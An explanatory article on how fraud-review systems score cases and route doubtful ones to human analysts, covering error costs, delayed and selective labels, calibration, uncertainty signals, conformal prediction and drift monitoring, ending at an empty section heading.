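# Human-AI collaboration in fraud review: when an automated system is underperforming and when to escalate to an expert

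## How does fraud review work, and where do people decide?

Fraud review is the process by which banks, merchants and public agencies decide whether a payment, an application or a claim is genuine. Software does most of this work. A statistical model, trained on past cases with recorded outcomes, gives each new case a fraud score, and the organisation sets cut-offs that determine what happens next. Cases with low scores go through, while those with high scores are stopped or sent to an analyst, a person trained to decide whether a flagged case is fraud. Organisations rely on software because there are too many cases for people to review them all. An online merchant, for instance, may receive thousands of purchases a day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people reviewing the most difficult 5% of cases. People are still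 useful because they learn quickly from a few examples and can use knowledge that isn't in the model's data.

The hard part is knowing when the automated system is likely to be wrong, and then getting the case to someone with the skill, time and authority to decide it.

### One card payment, from score to outcome

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the system a large, unnamed online merchant used in the autumn of 2019. A random forest, which is a model that combines many decision trees, scored every card transaction from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approved payments that scored under 500, which were 82.1% of transactions, and automatically declined those that scored above 617, which were another 3.2%. People decided on payments that scored from 500 to 617.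 The merchant's own rules also sent analysts some transactions that scored outside this range. These made up 6.2% of the data set. People reviewed roughly 15% to 21% of all transactions, depending on how these cases are counted.

Suppose a payment scores 560. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study at the same merchant, describes the transactions in this band as those about which the model is more uncertain. An analyst opens the payment and sees its score, the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the approximate location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a more senior analyst, who does further research or contacts the customer to ask whether they made the purchase. Escalation is much more likely to end in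 the right decision, but it takes far more time. In their calculations, Amarasinghe and colleagues counted ten minutes for each escalation and assumed that the senior analyst is always right, which is a generous assumption.

Only 15% of the transactions in the band were fraudulent, so an analyst who declined everything doubtful would mostly be turning away honest customers.

A wrong decision can go two ways. A false positive is a legitimate case treated as fraud. The customer may pay by another method, abandon the purchase, or take all future business elsewhere. A false negative is a fraudulent case treated as legitimate. The real cardholder disputes the charge and gets the money back, while the merchant loses the goods and pays a surcharge. If this happens often, word spreads among fraudsters and the card processors impose penalties.

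After consulting the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the cost of each kind of error. They set the cost of a false negative (approving a fraud) at three times the value of the purchase. For a false positive (declining an honest customer), they assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times the purchase, which comes to 0.8 times the purchase's value. On a $100 order, these errors cost $300 and $80 respectively. If approving and declining were the only options, declining would cost less on average once the probability of fraud passed 0.8/3.8, or about 21%, so a merchant with these costs can sensibly refuse a purchase that is probably honest. The costs are estimates for one business, and different estimates would change the cut-off.

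A fraudulent payment that was approved comes to light through the dispute process, which Visa's *Dispute Management Guidelines for Visa Merchants* (2024) describes. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, the bank sends the dispute to the merchant's card processor, and the processor forwards it to the merchant, which either pays or contests it with documents. If the merchant cannot answer the claim, it bears the loss, but if the merchant's account holds too little money, the processor does. The time limit for a fraud dispute is 120 days, according to ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*. The label, meaning the record of whether a case was fraud, can therefore arrive months after the decision.

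Labels of this kind are also unreliable. Visa's *Other Fraud* lists confusing merchant names as a common cause of online fraud disputes, because cardholders mistake legitimate charges for fraud. Some customers also misuse the dispute process to challenge purchases they did make. Merchants in Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) attributed 17% of fraud disputes to such misuse. A declined payment produces no dispute, so, as Leitão and colleagues point out, a merchant can discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase through. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In practice, the merchant learns of its false negatives late and never learns of many of its false positives.

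That is a reason to be less confident in the industry's own figures. The 2026 survey, which the Merchant Risk Council (2026), a trade association, released with Visa, covered 1,278 professionals in 37 countries. Merchants reported screening 21% of orders by hand, down from 25% in 2024, and declining 18% of the orders they screened that way. Most (65%) put their false positive rate between 2% and 10%. Merchants can count the orders they screen and decline, but their false positive rate is closer to a guess because it depends on what blocked customers would have done.

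### Why most alerts are false

An alert is a case that a model or rule has flagged for human review. The public data for estimating how many alerts are mistakes are better for bank account applications than for card payments. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of one million artificial applications, generated from the real records of a large consumer bank. About 1.1% of them are fraudulent, and the monthly rate ranges from 0.85% to 1.5%.

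Three measures describe a model's performance on such data. Recall is the share of fraud cases that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraud. Banks often fix the false positive rate in advance, typically at 5%, because any honest applicant they flag may take offence and go to a competitor. At a 5% false positive rate and 50% recall, the million applications divide as follows.

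| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 5,500 | 5,500 | 11,000 |
| Legitimate | 49,450 | 939,550 | 989,000 |
| Total | 54,950 | 945,050 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 5,500 out of 54,950, so about one alert in ten is fraud. The false positive rate sounds small, but it applies to a group ninety times larger than the group of fraudsters. Writing $\pi$ for the share of fraud among all cases, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false positive rate,

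$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

A better model raises precision only a little. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the first three months of the same data, and it reached a recall of 57.9% at a 5% false positive rate in the fourth month. At those rates, it would catch 6,369 frauds in the million applications, and precision would rise to 11.4%. Precision depends far more on the share of fraud in the pool. In a pool with 15% fraud, like the merchant's review band, a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5% would give a precision of 64%.

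Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here. It is 94.5% in the table above, but a model that never flagged anything would score 98.9% and catch no fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) makes the same point about real account-opening data from a large retail bank, where the fraud rate was about 1%.

The effect of the 49,450 false alerts depends on where people make decisions. If the bank automatically rejects every flagged application, that many honest applicants are denied an account. If analysts review the alerts first, they must open about ten files to find one fraud. Alves and colleagues describe the second arrangement as common in practice. The model flags the highest-scoring cases, analysts make the final decision on those, and the system accepts the rest. There is one cut-off and no automatic block, so analysts decide every rejection. The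 merchant's system had two cut-offs and rejected its highest-scoring payments without human review.

### Other kinds of fraud review

A wrong rejection can mean that someone opening an account loses access to banking and credit, and Jesus, Pombal and colleagues note that European Union law treats holding an account as a basic right. In their tests, the best-performing models wrongly flagged applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones. The bank bears the whole cost of a missed fraud, usually a credit line that the fraudster uses up at once. It has fraud labels only for the applicants it accepted. An application can usually wait a little, whereas an online shopper is waiting for an order. Alves and colleagues, for example, model review capacity, the number of cases that the available analysts can decide in a given period, in batches such as a working day.

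Money-laundering monitoring is slower, and its outcomes are less clear. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes the analyst's first decision, which again has three possible conclusions: the alert has an innocent explanation, the customer needs continued monitoring, or the matter should become a case for deeper investigation and perhaps a report to the authorities. A US bank generally has 30 days to file such a report after it first detects the relevant facts, and up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) from the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, and the banking regulators.

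A filed report does not establish whether anyone laundered money. *AMLgentex* (2025) warns that investigators swamped with false alerts may flag transactions merely out of caution and may close cases they should have pursued. A model trained on their decisions would learn both habits. Records of closed cases can also be sparse, because FinCEN does not require banks to document a decision not to file. An unjustified report puts an innocent customer under suspicion, while a missed case mostly harms people outside the bank.

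People who claim benefits may have very little money to fall back on. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, a benefit for people out of work or on low incomes, and offers new claimants an advance. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model - Fairness Assessment* reports that it provided 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. A model trained on past fraudulent claims scores requests for advances and refers those above a threshold to staff, according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*.

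The department's human review works quite differently from the merchant's. Staff see no risk rating and do not know that a model produced the referral. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) adds that high-risk referrals arrive mixed with a control group, to reduce staff bias. People make all the payment decisions and claimants can appeal, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*; a refused advance does not end the underlying claim or prevent another request. Even a correct decision can come too late for an honest claimant, though, and the department analyses whether referrals delay legitimate payments. Elsewhere in the benefit system, Jamie Thunder of the charity Z2K told *Big Issue*, a Universal Credit claim suspended by a separate review team can stay suspended for months.

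### A doubtful case and a failing system

The payment that scored 560 is a doubtful case. The model cannot distinguish it well from similar payments, and the score partly reflects this, so a person should review it. If the analyst is also unsure, a senior colleague can call the customer. The system may be working as intended even though this payment needs human review.

A system can also get worse as a whole, and the doubtful cases may not reveal it. Suppose fraudsters find a way to buy from the merchant that reliably scores 300. The system approves every one of these payments, no analyst sees them, and the review band looks normal until the disputes arrive. Or suppose honest customers change their habits and begin to score above 617. The system blocks their payments, and no disputes follow. Escalating more cases from the review band would not help in either situation. Someone has to examine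 the system's decisions in bulk and have the authority to move the cut-offs, replace the model or stop automatic decisions.

Such changes over time are called drift, whether they occur in the cases themselves or in the relation between their features and fraud. Leitão and colleagues list several sources of drift: new trends in the data, fraudsters who adapt to the detection system, and analysts whose judgement shifts as they learn.

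Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department found the British benefits model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, but that those referrals were less likely to be correct. The department concluded that "the model is not working as effectively as we would expect". A member of staff could have decided one of these referrals properly without noticing the fault, because it can't be seen in a single file. The comparison does not show whether the model had got worse or had been weak for this group from the start.

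Even over many alerts, the share that turn out to be fraud can be a misleading measure of a model's performance, because it also depends on how common fraud is. Take the account-opening model with 50% recall and a 5% false positive rate. In a month when 0.85% of applications are fraudulent, 7.9% of its alerts are correct. If fraud rises to 1.5%, that share rises to 13.2%, although the model is no better. More dangerously, a rise in fraud can hide a decline in the model. If recall fell from 50% to 28% during that same rise in fraud, analysts would find about the same proportion of fraud among their alerts as before.

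## How can a system tell which cases it is likely to get wrong?

A doubtful case may be ambiguous or unfamiliar. An ambiguous case has features that fit both fraud and honest use. Suppose a customer has a $400 phone sent to an address the merchant has never seen. Some orders like this are gifts and others are thefts, and the merchant's records include many of each. More records of the same kind would not show whether this order is fraudulent, but a call to the customer might.

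An unfamiliar case is unlike anything in the training data. When a merchant starts selling gift cards, for instance, its model has no past gift-card orders to learn from. Pearson's (2024) thesis at Lisbon's Instituto Superior Técnico, *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, links ambiguity to randomness in the outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty) and unfamiliarity to gaps in what the model has learned (epistemic uncertainty).

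The payment that scored 560 is probably ambiguous. Each tree in a random forest uses a series of yes-or-no questions to group a payment with past payments that have the same answers. The score reflects the share of fraud in those groups, so a middling score usually means that some similar past payments were fraudulent and others were legitimate.

An unfamiliar payment goes through the same questions and always lands in some group, even if the past payments there resemble it only in the few features that the trees checked. Its score could be 20, 560 or 950, so a low score is no evidence that the model has seen a similar payment before. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this argument about image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane with high confidence because the airplane happens to share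 a feature that separates the two animals.

### Calibrated probabilities

For ambiguous cases, the most direct signal of a likely error is the predicted probability of fraud, provided the system is well calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. To test calibration, a team takes cases with known outcomes that were not used in training, groups them by predicted probability, and compares each group's average prediction with its actual share of fraud. Of 1,000 payments with predictions around 20%, about 200 should turn out to be fraud.

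A reliability diagram plots this comparison for every group. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, so an error of 0.05 means predictions are off by five percentage points on average. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) also uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for no fraud).

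Because fraud is rare, a model can easily do well on these tests. A model that gave every bank account application a 1.1% probability of fraud would be almost perfectly calibrated on the million applications, but it could not tell fraudulent applications from legitimate ones. Most real predictions are also close to zero, and that large group can hide serious errors near the cut-offs, where decisions change. Checking the groups around the cut-offs separately helps, but selective labels still limit the test to payments that the merchant let through.

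Many fraud scores are too high because of how teams train the models. As Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi explain, an algorithm that maximises overall accuracy tends to classify everything as legitimate when fraud is rare. Teams often address this by undersampling, which means keeping all the fraud cases but randomly removing most of the legitimate ones. Suppose 100 of 1,100 similar payments are fraudulent. If the team keeps a tenth of the legitimate payments, the training data contains 100 of each kind, and the model learns to give these payments a score of 0.5. The true probability of fraud is 100 in 1,100, or about 9%.

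According to Liu, Dal Pozzolo and three co-authors derived a correction in 2015. If $s$ is the score, $b$ the share of legitimate cases kept and $p$ the corrected probability, removing legitimate cases multiplies the odds of fraud by $1/b$:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{1}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{bs}{bs - s + 1}.$$

With $b = 0.1$, a score of 0.5 means a 9% probability of fraud, a score of 0.9 means 47%, and a score of 0.99 means 91%. This correction matters a great deal when a team compares scores with a cost-based cut-off. If the merchant whose costs justified declining payments above a 21% probability of fraud used uncorrected scores, it would start declining them at a true probability of 2.6%. The correction does not change the order of the cases, so it makes no difference to a team that reviews the highest scores first.

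The formula works only if the team removed legitimate cases at random. It fails for SMOTE, a method that balances the data by creating artificial fraud cases between real ones, because the artificial cases change the features of fraud in the training data as well as how common it is. In Liu's tests of SMOTE, the formula barely changed the calibration error (0.090 before and 0.096 after). Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve from scores to observed frequencies in a separate set of cases, cut the error to 0.026.

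Another common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve instead. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that Platt scaling cannot properly calibrate a model that fits undersampled data perfectly. The formula above maps a score of 0 to a probability of 0 and a score of 1 to a probability of 1, but the S-shaped curve never reaches exactly 0 or 1.

Liu measured how undersampling affects calibration on five public datasets, none of them about fraud. The average calibration error rose from 0.052 to 0.186. The worst increase, from 0.008 to 0.395, came from a dataset with only 34 rare cases, where balancing left about 50 examples to train on. Training on an equally small balanced sample produced nearly the same error, so that figure mostly reflects a lack of data, and a large payment company need not expect anything so bad. The usual measures of detection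 barely changed, and one of them improved, so a fraud team that watched only those measures would not notice that its probabilities were wrong.

### Disagreement among models

Even a well-calibrated probability does not show whether the model has seen similar cases. One way to look for unfamiliar cases is to train several models with different random starting points or structures and compare their answers. The models should agree where training data are plentiful and disagree where there are none.

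*Uncertainty-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection Using Deep Learning* (2021) used 30 neural networks to estimate how certain fraud predictions were on 41,326 card payments. It also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation because it runs one network many times with different neurons switched off at random. The study sorted predictions by whether they were correct and whether the system had marked them as certain. It treated "false certainty", a wrong prediction marked as certain, as the worst category because nothing would prompt a person to check it. Half the payments in the data were fraudulent, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform where fraud is around 1%.

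The study measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest when that average is 50%. High entropy can mean either that a payment is ambiguous or that it is unfamiliar. If all 30 networks give a payment a 50% probability of fraud, their predictions agree and the payment is ambiguous. If 15 give it 1% and 15 give it 99%, the average and its entropy are the same, but the networks have learned incompatible rules. A team can separate the two situations by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. The result, called mutual information, is zero when the networks agree and 0.92 bits, out of a maximum of 1, in the 15–15 split.

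Disagreement among the networks can only reveal gaps that they fill in differently. If all 30 have learned to give low fraud scores to small purchases from a customer's usual device, they will also give low scores to small purchases by a fraudster who has taken over that device. Li and colleagues include such ensembles among the remedies that they think fail to solve the problem.

### Distance from the training data

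A system can test more directly whether a case is unfamiliar by comparing it with the training data. It can measure how far the case is from past ones, or estimate the density of past cases around it. Both results depend on the features used in the comparison, which are often the internal features of a model trained to do something else.

Li and colleagues trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard distance measure could pick out pictures of dogs. The measure scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training hadn't required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it hadn't learned features that distinguish them. With larger networks, keeping only the most useful features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image worked worse for others, so someone would have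 to know what the new cases looked like before choosing the features to detect them.

The figures come from images, but the same problem could easily arise with payments. A model trained on stolen-card fraud won't necessarily learn the features that distinguish a new refund scam from ordinary shopping. Unfamiliar cases are not necessarily fraudulent. A customer's first purchase abroad may be unlike anything in the training data, which is a good reason to ask a person to review it rather than decline it.

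### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of plausible labels. For a payment, the set can contain "legitimate", "fraud", both or neither. A simple system acts automatically on payments whose set has one label and sends the rest to people. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) discusses this use of conformal prediction.

Here is how it works with a separate threshold for each label and a target of 90%:

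1. The team sets aside 199 known frauds and 1,999 known legitimate payments that it did not use for training. These form the calibration set.
2. It gives each payment a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. A large score means that the model fitted that payment badly.
3. Among the frauds, it takes the 180th smallest score, because 90% of 199 + 1 is 180. Suppose this is 0.93, so 180 of the frauds had a predicted fraud probability of at least 7%.
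4. Among the legitimate payments, it takes the 1,800th smallest score. Suppose this is 0.12, so 1,800 of them had a predicted fraud probability of at most 12%.
5. A new payment gets the label "fraud" if its predicted probability is at least 7% and the label "legitimate" if it is at most 12%.

A payment with a 3% probability of fraud is then labelled only "legitimate", one with 30% is labelled only "fraud", and one with 10% gets both labels and goes to an analyst. With a stronger model, the thresholds might leave a gap between them, and payments in the gap would get no label. That empty set would still only show that the payment had a middling score. Conformal prediction built on a model's probabilities is therefore no better at detecting unfamiliar cases than the probabilities themselves.

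The method guarantees that, over many cases, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. It requires no assumptions about the model or the shape of the data except exchangeability. *Reliable Classification with Conformal Learning and Interval-Type 2 Fuzzy Sets* (2025) explains exchangeability to mean that the order of the cases makes no difference, so new cases come from the same mixture as the calibration cases.

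The guarantee covers all cases together, and a set with both labels is never wrong. If half the cases get both labels and the overall error rate is 5%, the error rate among the other half is 10%. A payment labelled only "fraud" can also be more likely legitimate than fraudulent. Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, tested the method on simulated bank transfers, of which about 0.17% were illicit. At a 90% target, their best model labelled 14.6% of the transfers only "illicit". Their coverage figures imply a share closer to 11%, but on either figure at least 98% of those labels were wrong, so automatically blocking transfers with that label would stop mostly legitimate ones.

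A single threshold for both labels can meet the overall target while falling short on fraud. Because fraud is so rare, a system that labelled every application "legitimate" could meet a 95% target without recognising any fraud. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Graph Prototype-conditioned Conformal Prediction for Fraud Detection*, tested a standard method with a shared threshold on one dataset of online reviews and three of financial transactions. At a 95% target, it covered only 71% to 90% of the frauds.

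Separate thresholds help. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), they covered an average of 92.2% of the rare cases across 15 datasets, against a target of 90%. They also create work for analysts. On one of the transaction datasets used by Chen and colleagues, separate thresholds raised coverage of fraud from 90% to 95%, but at least a third of the legitimate transactions got both labels and would have gone to a person. Their own method, which also compares each transaction with related ones, reduced that share to about a tenth while covering 96% of the frauds.

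Drift removes the guarantee, because the calibration cases no longer represent the new ones. In the worked example, 90% of past frauds had a predicted probability of at least 7%. If fraudsters change their methods and their payments now get a predicted probability of 3%, the system labels them all "legitimate", but its thresholds and stated 90% guarantee don't change. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on one period and tested on the next, the standard method covered only 78% of all cases on one dataset, instead of the promised 95%. Some newer methods adjust the target as outcomes arrive, but a fraud label can take months to arrive.

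### Comparing the signals

A risk-coverage curve shows whether a signal finds the cases that the model gets wrong. Coverage is the share of cases that the model keeps, and risk is its error rate on them. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces the underlying idea, letting a model decline to answer, to work by Chow in 1970. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to rank the cases by confidence, keep the most confident fraction, record the error rate, and repeat this for every fraction up to 100%. The area under the curve summarises the result, and a smaller area is better.

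The million bank account applications give two points on such a curve. If the system accepted every application, its coverage would be 100% and its error rate 1.1%. If it handed the 54,950 flagged applications to people, coverage would fall to 94.5%, and 5,500 frauds would remain among the 945,050 applications it accepted, an error rate of 0.58%. Handing over the same number at random would have left the error rate at 1.1%, so the score is informative. But the 0.58% rate makes the system look much better than it is, because those 5,500 frauds are half of the total.

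For rare fraud, then, a team should also plot the share of frauds that the model misses. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) plotted the equivalent for ten signals on medical data with rare critical conditions. Two of the signals were compared when each sent 20% of all cases to people, though not the same cases. With mutual information, 33.4% of the critical cases went to people, and the model missed 33.9% of the critical cases it kept. With a measure that focused on uncertainty about the critical conditions, only 27.2% went to people, yet the model missed a smaller share of the rest (30.2%).

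### Sending unfamiliar applications to people

Pearson used the same artificial bank account data to test a conformal method designed for unfamiliar cases. The method estimates how densely past frauds and past legitimate applications surround a new application, rather than how probable fraud is, and sets a density threshold for each group. An application below both thresholds resembles neither group, so it gets an empty set and goes to a person. For the rest, the system uses learning to defer, which estimates whether the model or a particular person is more likely to be right.

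The test covered alerts from the last month of the data. Pearson added random noise to a fifth of them to imitate unfamiliar cases. The human experts were also simulated. At the higher noise levels, the method gave nearly all the altered applications an empty set. The table shows the average cost of mistakes per 100 alerts when five experts handled 40% of them, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongly rejected applicant as 0.056.

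| Noise | Density check plus learning to defer | Learning to defer alone | Density check alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 5.06 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categorical features only | 4.81 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Low | 5.18 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium | 5.25 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High | 4.83 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

The density check made no difference when only numerical features changed, but it cut the cost by 18% at the highest noise level. A second method in the thesis, which pulls the model's scores towards uncertainty in sparse regions, did about as well at low noise but worse at high noise (5.48). At high noise, a strict rule of sending unfamiliar cases to people worked better than gradually adjusting the scores.

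These results are a fair ranking of the routing methods, but they don't show that any of them is worth using at these costs. About 88 of every 100 alerts were legitimate, so rejecting every alert would cost about 4.9 per 100 (88 × 0.056), less than most of the figures in the table. Pearson did not include this policy in the comparison. Rejecting every alert does well because the thesis derived its costs from the alert threshold, which makes the average alert worth rejecting.

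### Fraud that looks ordinary

The main objection to relying on uncertainty is that a competent fraudster tries to make an application look normal, whereas random noise makes it look strange. If the fraudster copies honest behaviour well, the score is low, the models agree, and the case falls in the densest part of the data, so the system approves the payment with confidence.

By Pearson's figures, the model that raised the alerts caught only 50.93% of fraud over the five months in which it ran. The system checked only alerts for unfamiliarity, so roughly half the frauds never reached that check. Extending the check to every application would catch unusual frauds that the model scored too low to raise an alert, but it would also put many more honest applicants under review. It would not catch frauds that resemble honest applications in every recorded feature.

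The objection is weaker when fraud looks ordinary only in isolation. A single transfer may look normal even though the accounts around it form a laundering ring. Shahbazi and colleagues found that, on simulated transfers, a model that used the links between accounts scored 65% on a combined measure of precision and recall, while a conventional model with the same account and payment features scored 38%. Chen and colleagues also improved their prediction sets by giving more weight to related transactions that resembled known fraud. Both methods learned from labelled examples, so these results don't show that either would recognise a scheme nobody has labelled yet.

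Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that, however good the signals are, scores and past labels cannot establish the current error rate of automatic decisions without some assumption about how fast fraud changes. Two companies could have identical payments, scores and past outcomes, yet every payment approved today could be genuine at one and fraudulent at the other. Their records would be the same until today's labels arrive, so any rule based on those records would have to give both companies the same answer. Uncertainty signals can help a team decide which doubtful cases to send to analysts, but people also have to check a random sample of confident approvals to find the mistakes among them.

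## How can a team tell that the system is getting worse before outcomes are known?

The most reliable way to measure a fraud system is to wait for the labels and count its mistakes. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured this wait in one real card system in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*. Analysts had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took a week to ten days to block. Meanwhile, about 70% of the accounts had at least three more transactions within a day of the first fraud.

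If no analyst investigates, the label has to come from the customer, who may not notice the charge for weeks. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard put the delay between a payment and its confirmed label at one to six months in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (2025).

Most legitimate payments are never confirmed as legitimate. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* that card companies count a payment as genuine once enough days have passed without a dispute. Recent fraud therefore looks rarer than it is. Suppose 100 frauds happen every week and customers report 40 of them within seven days. The count for last week will be 40, while the count for a week several months ago will be close to 100, even though the amount of fraud is the same. A fair comparison counts only disputes made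 within seven days of each payment.

Alarms that depend on labels are late for the same reason. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) used simulated mental-health data to test an alarm for a drop of more than 5% in precision. With immediate labels, the alarm went off soon after the classifier began to fail. With delays realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off during the simulation. Having few labels also makes detection harder. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer, 2022) tracked a classifier's error rate on one artificial dataset and got good detection only when people labelled more than a quarter of the cases and the labels arrived within about 200 time steps.

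### Three kinds of drift

What a team can detect in the meantime depends on what has changed. The simplest change is in the mix of cases. For example, a sale brings a merchant thousands of first-time customers who are as honest as earlier first-time customers. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call this virtual drift, while others call it covariate drift. It does little harm if the model learned from enough similar customers.

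The fraud rate can also change. Suppose criminals publish a batch of stolen card numbers and fraud rises from 1% to 2% of payments, but thieves buy the same things in the same way as before. A payment that had a 20% probability of being fraudulent now has a probability of about 34%. The model still ranks payments in the right order, but its probabilities are too low, so a merchant that declines payments above 21% will approve some that it should decline.

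The most dangerous change is in what fraud looks like, which researchers call concept drift or real drift. Thieves who used to send goods to a new address might instead take over customers' accounts and use the saved address. An order to a saved address is then riskier than it was when the model was trained, even though the order looks the same.

These changes often happen together and at different speeds. Khan and Sadaoui distinguish between sudden drift, gradual drift, and recurring patterns such as holiday shopping. If a team compares December with November, holiday shopping may trigger an alarm every year.

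Once labels arrive, a team can distinguish a change in the fraud rate from a loss of skill by tracking recall and specificity (the share of legitimate cases that a model correctly lets through). Unlike precision, neither measure changes merely because fraud becomes more or less common. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) tested an alarm based on these measures on artificial streams and four real datasets. It gave no extra false alarms when only the mix of labels changed, whereas alarms based on the overall error rate did.

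### The population stability index

Without labels, the most common check is to compare the scores a model gives now with those it gave in a reference period. The population stability index (PSI) divides the scores into bands and adds up the changes. If $e_i$ is the expected share of cases in band $i$ and $a_i$ is the actual share,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

Every term is zero or positive, so a fall in one band cannot cancel a rise in another. Here is an example with three bands.

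| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 70% | 0.013 |
| Middle | 15% | 20% | 0.014 |
| High | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.062 |

A common rule of thumb sets the alarm at 0.2, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). In another version, given in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), anything below 0.1 means no substantial change. The value here, 0.062, is below both thresholds even though the top band's share of payments has doubled. If the system handles 100,000 payments a day and automatically declines those in the top band, it now declines 10,000 a day instead of 5,000.

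The fixed alarm levels also don't account for the number of cases. The critical review reports that the index value needed to rule out chance is lower for larger samples and higher when there are more bands. With three bands and 100 cases in each period, the usual chi-square approximation implies that chance alone would push the index above 0.12 about one time in twenty. With 10,000 cases in each period, that threshold drops to about 0.001, so the 0.062 in the example would almost certainly reflect a real change.

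A larger problem is that fraud is too rare to move the index much. Of the million bank account applications discussed earlier, the model flagged 5.5%, which included half the fraud. If every fraudster it used to catch learned to score below the cut-off, recall would drop from 50% to zero, but the flagged share would only fall from 5.5% to 4.9%. With two bands, flagged and not flagged, the index would be 0.0006.

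Replacing the rule of thumb with a statistical test would not solve this. At that volume, a test would detect the change, but also many others that don't matter. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test was highly significant and none of the changes mattered in practice. It is more useful to watch each band separately, particularly those next to a cut-off, and to work out how many people a change affects.

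### Features, confidence and disagreement

A team can calculate the same index for each feature, such as the purchase amount or the buyer's country. This helps to find the source of a change, which may be just a broken data feed, but it doesn't show whether the change is harmful. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, note that drift can come from a popular sale item, which mostly adds false positives, or from a real attack, which adds false negatives. Their system, built at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, lists the transactions and features that best explain each alarm so that a person can tell the two apart. They tested it on more than 22 million transactions from five real fraud datasets, and experts judged the events it detected to be useful.

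Checking many features also produces many false alarms. A team that tests 22 unrelated features at the usual 5% level can expect at least one false alarm about two times in three. In the mental-health simulation, which had 22 features, alerts appeared sporadically before anything had changed. Yet when the classifier reached its breaking point, tests on the three most important features still found no significant change.

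A team can also monitor the model's confidence. If more payments than usual score near the middle, the model may be less able to distinguish fraud from honest payments. This check misses confident errors, such as low scores for fraud that closely imitates honest behaviour.

Some tools use calibrated probabilities to estimate performance. For cases whose labels have not arrived, Prati and de Faria count an approved payment with a 20% probability of fraud as 0.2 of a missed fraud and 0.8 of a correct approval. In their tests, this recovered recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision and specificity. The estimates depend on how well the probabilities are calibrated. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, warns that they typically make a model look better than it is when fraud patterns change, because the probabilities still reflect the old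 patterns.

A team can also run a second model alongside the first and track how often they disagree. More disagreement may mean that more cases are unlike the training data, but models trained on the same old data can also make the same mistakes and still agree.

### A change that no monitor detected

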